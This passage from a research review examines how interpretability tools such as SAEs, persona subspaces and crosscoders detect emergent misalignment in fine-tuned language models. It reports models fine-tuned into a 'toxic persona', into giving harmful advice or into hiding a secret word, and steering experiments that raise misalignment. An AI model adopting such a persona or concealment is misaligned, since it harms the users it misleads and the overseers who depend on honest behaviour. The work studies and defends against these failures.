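In both studies, the researchers found their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026) avoided this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* by fixing the directions before any fine-tuning. The study uses no SAE, so its results can't depend on which features an SAE learned.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the description changed, so the difference in activations had to come from it. Nadaf repeated this with several descriptions and kept the four main directions of the resulting differences for each of four fields.

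If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of $k$ dimensions, their overlap is

$$O(U,V) = \frac1k\,\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}V$ divided by $k$. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/n$ for random ones in $n$ dimensions. With $k=4$ and $n=5{,}120$, the random value is about 0.0008. The persona subspaces from different fields had an average overlap of 0.513. Subspaces built from differences in writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, so sharing across fields isn't special to personas. But the core of the persona subspaces lay mostly outside the core of the style ones.

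Nadaf then removed a version of this subspace from the residual stream at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, replacing each vector $r$ with $r - UU^{\top}r$. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero on all 83 test prompts. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment steadily as more was added, up to 45.4 per cent, and almost all the answers were still coherent.

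This result shows that blocking these directions stops the misbehaviour from forming, which can't be shown by steering a finished model. However, the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice in its own narrow field, where its score fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If it never learned to give bad advice, it isn't surprising that the misbehaviour didn't spread. The score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the subspace carries broad misalignment in particular or bad advice of any kind.

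Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned had a smaller effect, cutting misalignment by 36 per cent (16.6 to 51.9). Negative steering in the SAE studies often eliminated nearly all the misalignment. But removal sets a component to zero, while negative steering can push it well past zero, towards the opposite of the persona. So even when negative steering suppresses nearly all the misbehaviour, the feature may have caused only part of it.

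The timing and type of edit also matter. Nadaf cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering *away* from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, perhaps because the model learned to compensate. Nadaf's own measurements all come from one 14-billion-parameter model that had already been through chat training, so they can't show whether the persona subspace formed in pretraining.

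### Whether a feature keeps its meaning

All comparisons with a reused SAE assume that a feature tracks the same thing in both models. A weaker requirement, that the SAE can still reconstruct the new model's activations, is easier to test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DLM-Scope* with Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such a model starts from a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. They trained one set of SAEs on the base model and another on its instruction-tuned version, then inserted both into the instruction-tuned model.

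At five layers from 1 to 23, the two sets of SAEs gave almost the same explained variance and raised the model's loss by almost the same amount. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the SAE trained on the base model raised the loss much more than the one trained on the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning may change the deepest layers most because they are closest to the output. The OpenAI study used a middle layer, where reusing a base model's SAE seems safer, but these results come from a diffusion model and may not apply to GPT-4o.

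Good reconstruction after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that the SAE's feature labels are still accurate. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model add the toxic persona direction to its activations whenever a user mentions cars. The direction is still in the dictionary, so the SAE could reconstruct those activations as accurately as before. Explained variance and loss would not reveal a problem, but the label would no longer describe when the feature is active.

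The steering results are a partial check, because if subtracting a persona feature's decoder direction still reduces misaligned answers after fine-tuning, the direction has kept at least some of its effect on the output. They don't test whether the feature still activates on the same inputs. To test that, a researcher could run the same ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models and correlate each feature's activations token by token. If both models use the same SAE, their features don't need to be matched first. A low correlation for a highly ranked feature would be a reason to rewrite its label from the fine-tuned model's activations.

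Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, rely on the premise without testing it, but one of their results is relevant to it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and found that 100 of the SAE's 28,672 features accounted for 25 per cent of the total change in activations. They then gave the original model a few worked solutions in its prompt. Of the 100 features that changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most after fine-tuning. Two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average.

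So much overlap would be surprising if fine-tuning had scrambled the features' meanings. But some features may be large and variable, and so change a lot whatever happens to the model. Comparing this overlap with the overlap after fine-tuning on an unrelated subject would help rule this out.

The study's main purpose is to predict how fine-tuning on one subject affects performance on others. Zhang and colleagues take the 100 features that the worked solutions changed most and measure how much those features respond to worked examples from another subject. They predict a larger change in performance when the response is larger. They compute this score from the original model alone, so its success is little evidence of whether an SAE still works after fine-tuning.

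The predictions correlated with the real changes at above 0.7, including for models fine-tuned on code and on health dialogues. However, each correlation covers only a few subjects, and for the mathematics models the researchers picked the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. The score also predicts only the size of a change, not its direction. Performance fell in most subjects after the mathematics training, with drops for the Qwen model ranging from 0.19 percentage points in law to 9.8 in engineering. With reinforcement learning, the predictions were poor until the researchers replaced the predicted features with those that had actually changed, which they could know only after training.

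### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A reused SAE can show that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened a feature, but it can't contain a feature for something that only the fine-tuned model represents. A crosscoder trained on both models can, because it learns one dictionary with a separate decoder vector for each. In the notation of Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, the usual test of whether a feature belongs to one model is its relative decoder norm:

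$$R_i^{\text{base}} = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature, and a value near 0 suggests that fine-tuning created it.

That second reading can be wrong. Kassem and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues (2025), who identified two ways in which an L1 penalty misleads the test. The first is shrinkage, the same effect that weakens activations in an ordinary SAE. Suppose that one concept has strength $a_{\text{base}}$ in the original model and $a_{\text{ft}}$ in the fine-tuned one. If a single feature represents it, contributing $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{ft}}$ to the two reconstructions, the loss is

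$$(a_{\text{base}}-c_{\text{base}})^2 + (a_{\text{ft}}-c_{\text{ft}})^2 + \lambda\,(c_{\text{base}}+c_{\text{ft}}).$$

The best value for each contribution is $a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a concept that grew from 0.25 to 1 gets contributions of 0 and 0.7. Its relative norm is then 0 when it should be 0.2, so a concept that existed before fine-tuning appears to be new.

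The other problem is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both models. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1+1) = 2\lambda$. Two separate features that fire on the same tokens incur the same total penalty, $\lambda + \lambda$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. Training therefore doesn't favour the shared version, and a researcher could report that fine-tuning removed one feature and created another when nothing had changed. TopK-style training discourages splitting because it limits how many features can be active, and the split version uses two places instead of one.

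Kassem and colleagues therefore use BatchTopK, which sets that limit across a batch of tokens. But this makes small changes harder to find. Narrow fine-tuning may alter the activations only slightly and on few tokens, so the available places go to common features that both models share. Their method, Delta-Crosscoder, reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for differences between the models and adds a term to the loss:

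$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here each $W$ contains one model's decoder vectors for the reserved features, and $z_\Delta$ contains those features' activations. The shared features can't reduce this term, so the reserved ones have to account for the change. The training data include replies that each model generated to general prompts, and both models process every reply. This brings out the effects of fine-tuning without anyone having to know what they are.

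Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. In each model, they steered with the three features that had the most extreme relative norms. They report that the method reliably found features that caused the trained behaviour and did better than earlier methods based on SAEs. It matched but did not outperform methods that use the difference in activations directly, without a dictionary, so the case for using a crosscoder depends on how useful its named features are.

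As usual, the feature labels need to be interpreted with caution. In one model with emergent misalignment, the strongest "toxic persona" feature responds to sexual role-play and manipulation, but also to words about cryptocurrency and investing. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the model's fine-tuning data, so some of these associations may reflect the narrow subject of the fine-tuning data rather than the persona. The researchers report that leaving this data out did not change the results qualitatively.

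Relative norm alone can't distinguish a new feature from a greatly amplified one, even in a perfectly trained crosscoder. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature ten times as strong on the same tokens, its relative norm $R_i^{\text{base}}$ is $1/11$, or about 0.09. A better test, from Kassem and colleagues, is to steer the *original* model with the feature. If that produces the trained behaviour, the original model could already use the direction, as GPT-4o could with its toxic persona direction.

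### Repeats with a second dictionary

The persona results have held up across several models and kinds of bad advice, but none of these studies reports repeating them with an SAE trained from another seed. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of most of their fine-tuned models and examined them all with one SAE. Vetter and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0 throughout. Three of the four Llama features they used to induce misalignment had appeared in earlier work by Arditi and Chen. Arditi and Chen also trained the SAEs, so both groups were searching the same dictionary, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separately trained SAEs. Kassem and colleagues got comparable results with a larger crosscoder, which tests the effect of dictionary size.

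In their crosscoder study, Fujisawa and Kondo did check whether features recurred across seeds, but those that did had no detectable effect on the task. Across these studies, some features have large effects and some recur across seeds, but researchers have not shown that any feature does both.

There is some reason to expect the toxic persona feature to recur in a new SAE. The features that vary most between seeds tend to respond to spelling and fire rarely, while this one responds to a kind of character over long stretches of text. Nadaf's results also suggest that persona information occupies a shared region of the residual stream, which a new SAE would have to cover. But with a dictionary of 2.1 million features, the SAE might well cover that region with several features that each steer weakly.

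A researcher could test this without matching any features. They would train a second SAE on Llama 3.1 8B from a new seed, repeat the ranking, labelling and steering on the same fine-tuned models, and check whether any of its features induces as much misalignment as the best one in the original dictionary. They could also steer with small groups of features to see whether the new SAE had divided the persona among them.
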